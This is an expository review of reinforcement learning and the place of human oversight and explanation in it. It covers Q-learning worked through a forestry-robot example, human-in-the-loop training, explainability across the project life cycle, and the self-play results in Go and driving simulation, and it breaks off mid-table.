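# Human oversight and explanation in the deployment of reinforcement learning

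## How reinforcement learning works and where people enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that a formula, a second trained model or sometimes a person produces after the program acts. The learning procedure then adjusts the program so that actions leading to high total reward become more likely. Nobody supplies the correct answer for each example, as they would in supervised learning, the usual way to train an image classifier.

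Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation, describes the central idea as specifying what the program should want instead of how it should behave. "Want" is shorthand for a scoring rule that the designer writes. Even a simple rule can produce a complicated strategy that the designer did not foresee. People may also coach the program while it learns, test the result and watch it in use. Researchers disagree about how much of this work people must keep doing themselves, and about whether they can do it without some account of why the program acts as it does.

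### The learning loop

The agent is the system that chooses actions and learns from reward, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the state, which describes the current situation (for example, a robot's position and battery charge), and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, the agent receives a reward, and the loop repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Some policies always choose the same action in a given state, while others assign each action a probability.

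The standard formal description of this loop is the Markov decision process. Ding defines it by five elements: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function that scores each transition, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real agents often see only part of the state; for example, a camera cannot see behind a tree. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual remedy, which is to give the policy a sequence of past observations.

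The agent's objective is to find the policy π that makes the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots \right]$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ is the reward for the second, and so on. The sum is an expectation because chance may affect both the environment and the policy. Discounting makes later rewards count less.

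A small example with invented numbers shows what the formula does. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use a forestry robot as their running case, so take a robot whose job is to identify trees. A rare tree stands three steps down a track with no turnings. The first two steps cost energy and score −1 each; the third reaches the tree and scores 10. The robot can also photograph the common tree beside it, which scores 4 and ends the run. With γ at 0.9, the two choices come out as follows:

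- Walking the track: −1 + (0.9 × −1) + (0.81 × 10) = 6.2
- Photographing the common tree: 4

These totals are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward, discounted as above, that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy needs no further planning. It takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state, so in this example it walks.

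The result depends on γ. At 0.5 the walk is worth only −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1, so the robot photographs the common tree instead. It chooses the walk only when γ is above about 0.76. A developer sets γ, and that setting can change what the robot does even when the forest and the rewards stay the same.

The robot does not start out knowing any Q-values. It has to estimate them, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Xiao and colleagues set out, does so by correcting the old estimate a little after every action:

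$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate for action *a* in state *s* and a new one, which adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state *s′*. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of that difference to add to the old estimate. If α is 0.5, γ is still 0.9 and every estimate starts at zero, the estimates for the three steps after one walk down the track are −0.5, −0.5 and 5. The robot has found the rare tree, but only the estimate for the last step reflects it. The estimate for the middle step rises to 1.5 on the second walk, and the estimate for the first step does not turn positive until the fourth. Learning is slow even on this short track because each walk carries information about the tree back by only one step.

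A table of estimates is enough when there are four or five entries. When the state is a camera image, there are too many possible states to list, so developers replace the table with a neural network that can estimate Q-values for states that did not appear in training. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly and need not derive the policy from Q-values. In both cases, a large set of numerical weights determines the behaviour, and a person cannot read it from those weights as they could from the robot's table.

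### Exploration, simulators and release

Suppose the robot has tried each option once. Its estimate for photographing the common tree is 2 (half of 4), and its estimate for walking down the track is −0.5. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will keep photographing the same tree and never learn that the walk is worth 6.2. To avoid this, it needs exploration, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known in order to learn from them. A common method is to take a random action a small fraction of the time. Too little exploration leaves the agent stuck with a mediocre habit, and too much wastes effort on actions it already has good reason to avoid. Retzlaff and colleagues list this trade-off first among the fundamental challenges of the field.

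A bad experiment in a video game only loses the game, but on a physical machine it can injure someone or break the machine. The machine's battery also limits how many experiments developers can run. They therefore do much of the training in simulators, where a robot can fall over a million times without hurting anyone or damaging hardware.

Simulators always leave out some of the real system, as Retzlaff and colleagues point out, and a policy that works well in simulation may do badly outside it or not transfer at all. This difference between the simulator and the world is called the simulation gap, or often the sim-to-real gap. For example, a simulated forest may have no wet leaves or mud on the camera lens. Training in the real world would close the gap, but it is expensive and slow, so developers generally accept some of it.

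Before deploying an agent, developers have to decide whether it will keep learning. If they freeze the policy, the agent uses the same policy that was tested, although it will still meet situations that the testers never tried. If they let the agent keep learning, it may adapt to a new season or type of terrain, but its behaviour can drift away from what was tested. Retzlaff and colleagues mention a middle course, in which developers keep the policy fixed until the environment changes and then retrain it.

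Agents of this kind now have uses beyond board games and laboratories. Xiao and colleagues review work on robots that grasp and walk, controllers for power grids and for heating and cooling buildings, and methods for adjusting drug doses in chronic disease. Retzlaff and colleagues add the navigation of balloons in the stratosphere and the recommender systems of Netflix and Spotify. Reinforcement learning is also used to train language models. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the reward is a score for the reply. ChatGPT's developers trained a reward model on people's judgements and then trained the chatbot to score highly on it. Ding applies the same methods to models that generate video.

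### The parts that people play

People do some of the work before learning begins. A developer decides what counts as a state, which actions are available and what earns reward, and then picks the algorithm and settings such as α and γ. The developer may also start the agent from a model already trained on existing data, so that it does not begin by acting at random. In the forest example, whoever set the photograph at 4 points and γ at 0.9 determined which behaviour was best before the robot moved.

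People can also teach the agent, and Retzlaff and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A trainer can rate what the agent has just done as +1 or −1, advise a particular action, pick the better of two stretches of behaviour, set a sub-goal, or demonstrate the task. A trainer can also rule out some actions so that the agent never spends time on them. The algorithm can use this input to change the reward, which is called reward shaping, or to change the choice of action directly, which is called policy shaping. Policy shaping doesn't need a well-formulated reward, but it assumes that the trainer knows a nearly optimal way to act.

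A little teaching can sometimes be enough, as the forestry robot shows. It had tried each option once and was about to settle for the common tree. If a forester steers it down the track four more times, its estimate for setting off rises to 2.35, above its estimate of 2 for photographing the common tree, and from then on it chooses the track unaided. This is an example of human-in-the-loop training, in which people give demonstrations, ratings, advice or corrections while the agent learns.

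Before the agent is deployed, developers and people who know the field test it under varied conditions to find faults it picked up in training. They then decide whether to release it, train it further or redefine the problem.

Human oversight means monitoring an agent with the knowledge and power to correct, override or stop it. An intervention is a single use of that power, in which a person blocks an action or replaces it with another. People intervene both during training and after deployment, and an intervention during training can also teach the agent if the algorithm learns from it.

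The phrase "human-in-the-loop" covers all of this, so its meaning varies. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, traces it to supervisory control, the engineering study of operators who oversee automated processes. In that field's definition, the operators program a computer from time to time and constantly receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop. Machine-learning researchers later borrowed the phrase for people who label data or coach a system interactively. Rahwan distinguishes this work, which aims to make the system more accurate or quicker to learn, from the use of people to regulate what a system does. A person who regulates a system spots and corrects misbehaviour, and can be held accountable if harm still occurs. The loop may be tight, as for a drone operator, or very slow, as for programmers who revise a self-driving car over several years.

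The term "human-in-the-loop" can cover two kinds of supervisor of a running system. One must approve each action before it happens, and the other watches while the agent acts and steps in when something looks wrong. Writers on autonomous weapons reserve "human-in-the-loop" for the first and call the second "human-on-the-loop". The difference matters when the person is distracted or slow. A robot that needs approval to fell a tree waits for an answer, whereas a robot that is only being watched fells the tree unless someone stops it. Rahwan's example of a pilot overseeing an autopilot is of the second kind, since the aircraft does not wait for permission to make each small correction.

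### Explanation, interpretability and who they are for

People who teach, test or supervise an agent may need to know why it acts as it does. The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" dominate the literature on this. Retzlaff and colleagues define explainability as the collection of methods that highlight the decision-relevant parts of a machine's representations and models. Under the definition of interpretability they adopt, a system is interpretable if its user sees and understands how it mathematically maps inputs to outputs. They describe explainability as active because its methods generate an explanation for a person, and interpretability as passive because the model itself is open to understanding.

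The forestry robot's table of Q-values is interpretable in this sense because anyone who knows the update rule can look up the two numbers for the starting point and see why the robot walks. This would no longer be possible if a neural network replaced the table, but a separate program could still produce an explanation. It might mark the region of the camera image that most affected the choice, or state in a sentence what the robot would have done had the track been blocked. Such an explanation is separate from the policy and can be wrong about it. Fidelity measures how accurately the explanation reflects what the policy computes.

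Retzlaff and colleagues acknowledge that authors use these terms inconsistently and sometimes interchangeably. Xiao and colleagues, for example, treat "understandability" and "explainability" as the same thing and divide it into two approaches: building models that are interpretable from the start, and generating explanations afterward for models that are not. A claim that an agent is "explainable" can therefore mean that a person can read its policy directly, or only that another program produces commentary on it.

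What counts as a good explanation also depends on who receives it, and Retzlaff and colleagues distinguish three audiences. The machine-learning specialist, or developer, knows how to build and interpret models and has time to analyze one in detail. The domain expert has experience and authority in the field where the agent will work but lacks the technical background to understand the model fully. For the robot, this would be a forester, who can tell at once that a route crosses ground too soft to hold it but could not interpret a plot of network activations. The end-user buys the finished product and works with it. End-users usually know something of the field but lack the expertise to judge whether a policy is correct and appropriate. They also have their own job to do while the agent runs, so an explanation for them must be quick to understand and must not interfere with their work.

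## The case for people and explanations at every stage

Retzlaff and colleagues, who supplied the forestry robot, argue that reinforcement learning is fundamentally a human-in-the-loop method, even when the finished agent does its job alone, and that explainability is critical to its success in real-world use. They call it "short-sighted" to ignore people and treat reinforcement learning as a fundamentally autonomous way of learning. Their paper also surveys explanation methods.

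### Their reasons

A video game has a score that can serve as a reward, but nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or considerate driving. Retzlaff and colleagues think human involvement is particularly useful where a reward is hard or impossible to define. The example they return to most is ChatGPT, which learned from people's judgements of its replies. Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raises the same difficulty in a workshop paper. People usually program the reward function by hand, and Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if every new environment needs another such function. This argument treats human effort as the bottleneck, so it supports looking for sources of reward that need less human effort at least as much as it supports adding people.

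Exploration on a physical machine is costly and risky, and a person who knows the environment can steer the robot towards places where reward is likely and away from places where it would be damaged. To show how much human guidance could reduce training, Retzlaff and colleagues mention AlphaGo and OpenAI Five, programs that learned to play Go and the video game Dota 2. These took one month and ten months to train, whereas training on human feedback can require only about 50,000 labelled samples. The comparison is loose because it sets months of computing against a number of labels, and the labels only adjust a language model that has already learned from a vast body of text.

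More problems appear when the agent leaves the simulator. Besides the simulation gap, Retzlaff and colleagues note that agents can generalise poorly, because they observe only a local part of the world in training but have to act sensibly beyond it, and because their goals and rewards may change after release. Someone then has to notice that the policy no longer fits and supply what the training lacked.

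Their remaining reasons are trust and responsibility. An agent's failures can injure people, so both regulation and ethics require that someone can answer for its safety. People will not use an agent they distrust, however good it is. Retzlaff and colleagues expect explanations to help with both, but the evidence on trust is less settled than they suggest. In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature with a future AI assistant for air-traffic controllers in mind. They believe explainability makes a system more trustworthy, but describe the evidence on whether it changes users' trust as inconclusive. More trust isn't always an improvement either because, as Retzlaff and colleagues note, people tend to see robots as human-like and overestimate what the robots understand.

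Missing rewards, costly exploration, the simulation gap and poor generalisation are reasons to want help from people, but they do not show that those people need to know why the agent acts as it does. To support that claim, Retzlaff and colleagues add the premise that people can correct, trust and take responsibility for an agent only if they understand its decisions.

### Four stages and four measures

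Retzlaff and colleagues divide a reinforcement learning project into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. They adapted this sequence from life-cycle models for ordinary software, adding a learning stage between building and testing and merging deployment with the monitoring that follows it. Ideally a project goes through the stages once, in order, but in practice it returns to earlier ones. These returns centre on evaluation, when testers may send the agent back for more training or ask the developers to redefine the whole problem.

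They judge explanations by four measures, which they take from a survey by Milani and colleagues:

- Fidelity can be tested by deleting one input and checking whether the policy's output changes as much as the explanation implied. Another test is the average squared error between what the policy does and what the explanation predicts.
- Relevance is how much the explanation bears on the user's task. Developers find out by asking users.
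- Cognitive load is the mental effort an explanation demands. Its size serves as a rough stand-in, for instance the number of features it mentions or the length of a path through a decision tree.
- Speed is the time it takes to compute, in milliseconds or seconds. Retzlaff and colleagues call this measure "performance", a word they also use for how well the agent itself does.

Relevance and cognitive load are hard to quantify, as they admit, because both depend on who is reading. A short explanation in unfamiliar terms can take more effort than a long one in plain words. The weight of each measure changes from stage to stage:

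| Stage | Main users | Fidelity | Relevance | Low cognitive load | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Machine-learning specialists | Yes | – | For quick checks | For quick checks |
| Learning | Domain experts, specialists | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Evaluation | Domain experts, specialists | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Deployment | End-users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Building and teaching the robot

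Machine-learning specialists make many choices during development that are hard to change later, so Retzlaff and colleagues want them to have two kinds of explanation. Quick, shallow explanations let specialists compare many versions of a model, and slow, detailed ones let them study a few snapshots closely. Both kinds should be comparable across versions, so that specialists can see whether a change had the intended effect. Development is the only stage at which Retzlaff and colleagues don't ask for explanations that the user can question or correct.

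For the forestry robot, the danger at this stage is an unnoticed mistake in the reward. Suppose the developer had typed 7 instead of 4 for photographing the common tree. Staying put would then earn more than the 6.2 for the walk, so the best policy would be never to set off. Retzlaff and colleagues suggest tools that let a developer ask why the robot stopped and which object it treated as an obstacle, or that present its policy as a short program. With the mistyped reward, a faithful explanation would correctly show that the common tree is worth more than the walk, and only someone who knows that the survey is meant to find rare trees would spot the error. Retzlaff and colleagues acknowledge that explanations alone will not uncover every fault, and recommend that developers also consult people who know the field and monitor performance figures.

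A forester joins at the learning stage and teaches the robot under the specialists' close supervision. The forester also eventually has to judge whether training is succeeding or the problem needs to be redefined. Explanations must now tell the forester what the robot has already learned, in language foresters use and quickly enough to avoid delaying the training. Most people who train an agent assume that its behaviour reveals what it knows, according to research that Retzlaff and colleagues cite, and trainers also tend to give more praise than criticism. The robot might slow down when it is uncertain and mark the doubtful patch of ground on its display, and the forester would tell it whether the way is passable. It could also learn about the terrain by following the forester along a safe route.

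Retzlaff and colleagues, citing Glanois and colleagues, warn that explanations of a partly trained neural network are unreliable and do not make sense, because the network has no coherent behaviour to explain. This problem affects two of their four stages. A robot has the most to gain from a teacher when it is a beginner, which is also when explanations of its behaviour are least useful. They leave it to specialists to decide when explanations have become informative. Pre-training may help, since the forester can then judge an agent that already shows some purposeful behaviour.

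### Testing the robot and sending it out

At evaluation, specialists look for glitches that arose in training, and domain experts judge whether the agent's behaviour makes sense, in single decisions and over a whole task. Together with the project's owners, they decide whether to release the agent. They need to know what the agent relies on, because high scores can mislead them. Retzlaff and colleagues give the example of an X-ray system that learned to recognise a hospital's mark on the image instead of the signs of pneumonia. Such a system does well on images from the same hospitals but fails elsewhere.

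Size is the main obstacle. A person can check ten blocks of code that summarise a policy but will struggle with a hundred, and many explanation methods have worked only on toy problems. An evaluator also needs to compare the trained agent with an untrained version to see what training added. For the robot, Retzlaff and colleagues propose trials in other kinds of forest, on rougher ground and in different weather. The testers should also make deliberate mistakes, such as sending it to a place it cannot reach or entering malformed data. They should run it for more consecutive tasks than it trained on, because an agent trained on ten may complete those and then start to misbehave. These trials would expose many faults without any explanation, but explanations would help to find the cause and might reveal a fault that the trials missed.

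At deployment, the vendor has to argue that the robot is safe, and the customer and end-user decide where and how to use it. Retzlaff and colleagues regard this as the most demanding stage because every requirement in the table applies and none can be relaxed. A worker beside a moving machine cannot wait an hour for a detailed analysis, as a developer can, and the machine may have little computing power to spare. In their example of a self-driving car, an explanation that arrives several seconds late comes after the driver should have intervened.

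Retzlaff and colleagues therefore make modest recommendations for the robot. Visual signals would show where it intends to go, and a warning light or alarm would come on when its uncertainty passed a threshold. A start-up check, like the one on a car's dashboard, would let the operator confirm that the robot had read its surroundings correctly. Short texts could justify its actions, and the operator should be able to turn explanations off. Much of this list does not explain why the robot acts. Retzlaff and colleagues acknowledge that signals of intent announce an action without explaining it, though they count them as part of explainability in the broad sense. The warning light would also stay off when the robot is wrong but its estimate of uncertainty is low.

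Their list of aids for end-users also includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a decision. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that these maps can mislead people and create false trust. An end-user at deployment is poorly placed to allow for that, though a specialist might.

Retzlaff and colleagues find few existing explanation methods suitable for real-time use. Most need too much computation, are too complex or don't explain things in terms the user understands. Those that work tend to come from autonomous driving, where the explanation is a box around an object on a screen. The researchers also warn that a robot that keeps asking for help loses its autonomy and much of its practical value, so it should mostly work alone and call on a person only when necessary. They do not say how often that would be, but a robot that needs an answer every few minutes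 might save a forester little work in identifying trees.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Andreas Holzinger, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, had earlier made a narrower case for medicine. In *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, Holzinger (2016) defined interactive machine learning as algorithms that can interact with agents, including humans, and can improve their learning through these interactions. The expert has to take part in the learning phase itself, step by step, so labelling data beforehand or checking results at the end does not count. Holzinger argued that data on rare diseases are scarce, and that people can often find patterns in a few examples where an algorithm needs many. He also hoped that involving an expert in the process would turn the "black box" into a "glass box". But he acknowledged that there was little quantitative evidence that interactive algorithms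 were effective, and practically none on how the interaction improved them. He noted that experiments are hard to repeat because human participants, unlike data, cannot be copied.

A year later, *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) formalized the idea for reinforcement learning. Many teaching methods of the time each worked with only one learning algorithm. Abel and colleagues instead placed a "protocol program" between the agent and its environment. A person can use it to change the state the agent observes, the reward it receives or the action that reaches the environment, without access to the agent's internals.

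Abel and colleagues illustrate action pruning with a grid that has a goal worth +1 and pits of lava worth −200. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the person stops the action from reaching the environment. The program then reports the agent's position as unchanged and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent becomes less likely to repeat the move without having fallen in, and it receives no sign that anyone intervened.

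A person who blocks actions may block a good one by mistake, and Abel and colleagues worked out how to avoid this when the person's knowledge is approximate. Let *Q*ₕ be the person's estimates of the Q-values under the best policy, and suppose that none of them is off by more than β (beta). The program blocks action *a* in state *s* when

$$Q_H(s,a) < \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta$$

The best action always passes this test, because the person may underrate it by at most β and overrate a rival by at most β, so the rival can appear better by at most 2β. A worse action can also pass, but its true value is at most 4β below the best. It may look up to 2β worse than the top-rated action, while the person overrates it by up to β and underrates the best action by up to β. This bound applies to each choice separately, so small losses can add up over a long run.

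For the forestry robot, walking is worth 6.2 and photographing the common tree is worth 4. If the forester's estimates are within 0.5 of the truth, the forester scores the walk at least 5.7 and the photograph at most 4.5. The gap of at least 1.2 is more than 2β, so the program always blocks the photograph. If the estimates can be off by 1, the forester might score the two at 5.2 and 5, and both actions would stay available. Rough estimates are therefore enough to rule out disasters, where the gap is huge, but not to settle close decisions.

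Abel and colleagues tested pruning in two small domains. The first was Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, to which they added a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit. Over 16 trials, agents that could not break the limit did much better early on. Agents without this restriction had nearly caught up after 400,000 actions, but their total return over that period was about five times worse because of the penalties they incurred while learning. In the second test, a taxi had to deliver a passenger on a 10-by-10 grid, and the program blocked it from dropping the passenger anywhere except the destination. Two learning algorithms earned more reward with this restriction, and one solved the task within a few episodes.

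In both tests, a short program did the blocking instead of a person, because a person would have had a great deal of work and would have slowed training down. The results therefore show how much correct, tireless advice helps, which is probably more than a person's advice would.

Abel and colleagues also planned for the person to stop supervising eventually. In a small environment, the program stores each catastrophic action when the person first blocks it, and the person can "retire" once the list is complete. In a large one, a classifier trained on the stored decisions takes over. They name several obstacles. The person may have to watch for a very long time before there are enough examples. The supervisor has to recognise danger early, since a fast car, for example, must brake well before a crash. The classifier must also catch every catastrophe, even though the situations it meets will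 change as the agent learns.

Mathewson and Pilarski (2022), in *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning*, defined interactive machine learning much more broadly. They wrote that all machine learning is interactive because people supply the data, the objective, the algorithm or the code. Their guide takes developers through ten steps, from stating a hypothesis to communicating the results. The guide advises developers to start by asking the people the system will affect how they would judge it. It also recommends a "premortem", in which developers imagine that the project has failed and work backwards to the causes. Retzlaff and colleagues cite the guide as support for the view that human-centred methods are essential. The guide offers practical advice but reports no experiment comparing projects that followed it with projects that did not.

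### Four claims that need separating

"Reinforcement learning needs people" can mean any of the following, and each asks for more than the one before:

1. People set up every reinforcement-learning problem.
2. People should guide the agent while it trains.
3. People should supervise its evaluation and its use.
4. People can do this guiding and supervising only if they receive explanations.

In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Matthew Taylor, another co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that people set up every problem, since they define the reward, decide to tackle the problem and decide to deploy the solution. This is nearly true by definition, but it is equally true of lifts, which people design, install and switch on, and which run without an operator. Taylor's point may justify the framing in his title, but whether a project also needs human-in-the-loop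 approaches depends on the project.

Whether an agent has people in its loop depends on how the loop is defined. On Mathewson and Pilarski's definition every agent does, while on Holzinger's an agent that learns alone from a reward someone wrote beforehand does not. Retzlaff and colleagues use both senses. Their first thesis needs the wide one, but they use the narrow one when they write that reinforcement learning has succeeded in drug discovery and in navigating stratospheric balloons "even without HITL" (human-in-the-loop), since no such cases could exist in the wide sense.

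The case for human guidance during training depends on the task rather than on the reinforcement learning set-up itself. Abel and colleagues describe the field's ordinary aim, in which an engineer designs the reward, the inputs and outputs and the algorithm, then intervenes only to debug. They consider this often infeasible because real problems are complex, rewards are hard to specify and some outcomes are dangerous. These difficulties would not apply to an agent learning a board game in a simulator. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) make the case for guidance in robotics, where it is more plausible. They object to collecting demonstrations in bulk and letting the robot learn from them in isolation. They argue that a person who interacts with the robot as it learns can save it trials, convey preferences and prevent catastrophic failures.

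Supervision in use is a separate matter from supervision during learning. An agent may learn alone and then work under an operator, as an autopilot might, or it may learn under close guidance and then run unattended, as Abel and colleagues intended when they let the person stop guiding it. The case for a supervisor depends on how serious a failure would be, how well testing has covered the conditions of use and whether a person could react in time. How the agent learned matters only to the extent that it affects these factors.

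The claim that people can do any of this only with explanations is the most ambitious of the four and has the least support in the earlier work. In Abel and colleagues' scheme, the agent is a black box to the person throughout. A person can keep the agent out of the lava if they know where the lava is, and a forester can stop a robot heading for soft ground without knowing why it chose that route. Mathewson and Pilarski list human interpretability among the things a developer may trade off, alongside cost, storage and learning speed. Holzinger himself says that doctors can often diagnose very reliably without being able to state the rules they follow. Hospitals have other reasons to rely on them, such as their training and record of results.

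There is still a good case for the weaker claim that explanations may well help when a person has to work out what is wrong and how to fix it, which is harder than pressing a stop button. For example, Abel and colleagues concede that a person who knows nothing about an agent's prior knowledge or how it explores cannot give it the most useful advice. Similarly, an evaluator who sees only high scores may approve an X-ray system that relies on hospital marks. To show that explanations help, an experiment would have to give two groups the same view of the agent and the same controls, but give only one group the explanation.

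## The opposing cases: learning from experience alone, and built-in safety limits

Two positions give people a much smaller role than Retzlaff and colleagues want. The first holds that human guidance limits what an agent can learn, so developers should let it learn from experience instead. The second holds that people are too slow and too fallible to keep a running agent safe, so a machine should enforce limits on what it does. A developer could accept both positions, and neither requires anyone to understand why the agent acts as it does.

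### Human knowledge as a ceiling

The best-known case for learning from experience alone is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He argues that researchers tend to treat the available computation as fixed, so they try to improve programs by adding what people know about the task. This helps for a while, but the cost of computation keeps falling, and programs that can use more of it overtake those built on human knowledge. For example, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton recommends building in only methods that let a program discover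 such knowledge for itself.

This is a generalisation from history about the long run, so relying on human knowledge may still be better for a project that has to finish next year. The generalisation also assumes that computation can be turned into experience. A chess program with twice the computation can examine roughly twice as many positions, but cheaper chips don't give a forestry robot a bigger battery, or more walks unless there is a good simulator of the forest.

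*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) applies the argument to language models. Silver and Sutton think that imitating human data has taken these models a long way but probably cannot make them superhuman in many important fields. They object to human ratings because an expert usually judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences, which they call prejudgement. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure those consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe and approves it is prejudging, whereas a person who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. Both signals come from people, so the proposal would still allow people to supply the reward.

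Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that learns from prejudgement cannot discover a better strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. That seems right, but it limits the agent to what people can recognise, which may be well above what they can do. Most readers can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write one. The argument about raters therefore doesn't establish Silver and Sutton's stronger claim that agents trained in this way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge.

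Their own proposal keeps a role for the user. A user might ask an assistant to improve their fitness, and a neural network would turn this goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust the network, so that a little human feedback directs much more learning without supervision. They cite AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, as an early example of the balance they expect. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

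Silver and Sutton admit that this approach increases some risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they argue that an agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour, and that people could correct a bad reward step by step. Correcting the reward still depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong, and the essay includes no experiment on how reliably they would.

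### Go

AlphaGo Zero is the classic evidence that human examples can hold an agent back. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). The program began with a randomly initialised network and played only against itself, a method called self-play. Before each move, it searched ahead, using the network to decide which lines to explore. The developers then trained the network to predict the search's chosen move and the winner of the game. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

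The two programs differed in too many ways for that score to show the effect of human games alone. For a better comparison, the team trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of strong human players. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours. The team also trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and had some hand-designed inputs.

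People still supplied the rules, the scoring, the search procedure and the knowledge that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. The rules matter most because they give the program a perfect simulator. Every game also ends with an exact score that nobody needs to judge.

*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached champion level in Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games. It also cautioned that self-play suits problems in which competition between agents generates the data the learner needs. Self-play may suit driving less well, because other road users are mostly not opponents.

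### Driving

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a driving policy from experience alone in a simulator called Gigaflow. The simulator places up to 150 road users on a map, from pedestrians to lorries, and copies of the one policy control them all. The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, not as camera images, and never sees a recording of human driving. One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single eight-processor machine. Each hour of training contains 42 years of driving, so nobody could have supervised every action.

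Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without training on any of them, and it beat the best previous system on each one. In Waymax, a simulator that uses recorded real traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged their policy to be at fault in five of these collisions. In a long simulation test, the policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents. For comparison, they cite an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers.

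The last comparison doesn't show that the policy drives more safely than people. All the vehicles in the long test ran the same policy, whereas human drivers have to cope with other human drivers. The test also used settings that put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training. The human collision figure is also too low, because police reports miss many minor collisions. The benchmark results are better evidence, although the other vehicles there follow simple rules or recorded paths. The researchers say that no claim about the physical world can follow until someone transfers such a policy to a real car.

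Gigaflow's agent learned alone, but its developers put human knowledge into the reward and the simulator. The reward has nine parts, covering things such as reaching the goal, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position and stopping at red lights. The developers also capped red lights at ten seconds during training, because the agent discounts later rewards and a long wait can make it worthwhile to run the light and accept the penalty. They made some simulated drivers brake for no reason or fail to see other vehicles, so that the policy would learn to drive defensively. Between training runs, they watched videos of collisions to find which came from faults in the simulator, and they repaired it many times.

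A later attempt to build a similar system shows how much these choices can matter. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy one. On the main CARLA benchmark, a set of simulated routes, their two policies had driving scores of 29 and 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. This does not refute the earlier result, because their networks were a tenth of the size, had far less experience (57 and 630 simulated years), and were not trained on CARLA's maps.

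More training alone seems unlikely to fix some of the faults. The Tartu reward does not cover giving way at stop lines, which the researchers treat as yield signs. In 63 test scenes where a car on a side road met one on a main road, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. The cars had learned to avoid each other largely without using the stop lines, and a human driver on the main road would not expect to yield.

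Safe driving depends on sharing conventions with the people on the road, but self-play can produce different ones. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies in the real world. The problem doesn't arise in Go, where a strong strategy works against any opponent.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving data it takes to correct the problem. Their reward was only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a small "anchor" policy to imitate recorded drivers, then trained a new policy by self-play with a penalty that grew as its action probabilities moved away from the anchor's. The policies learned from about 63 years of simulated driving and were tested among replayed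 human traffic in 10,000 scenes not used in training.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation with further tuning | 52 days | 1.6% |

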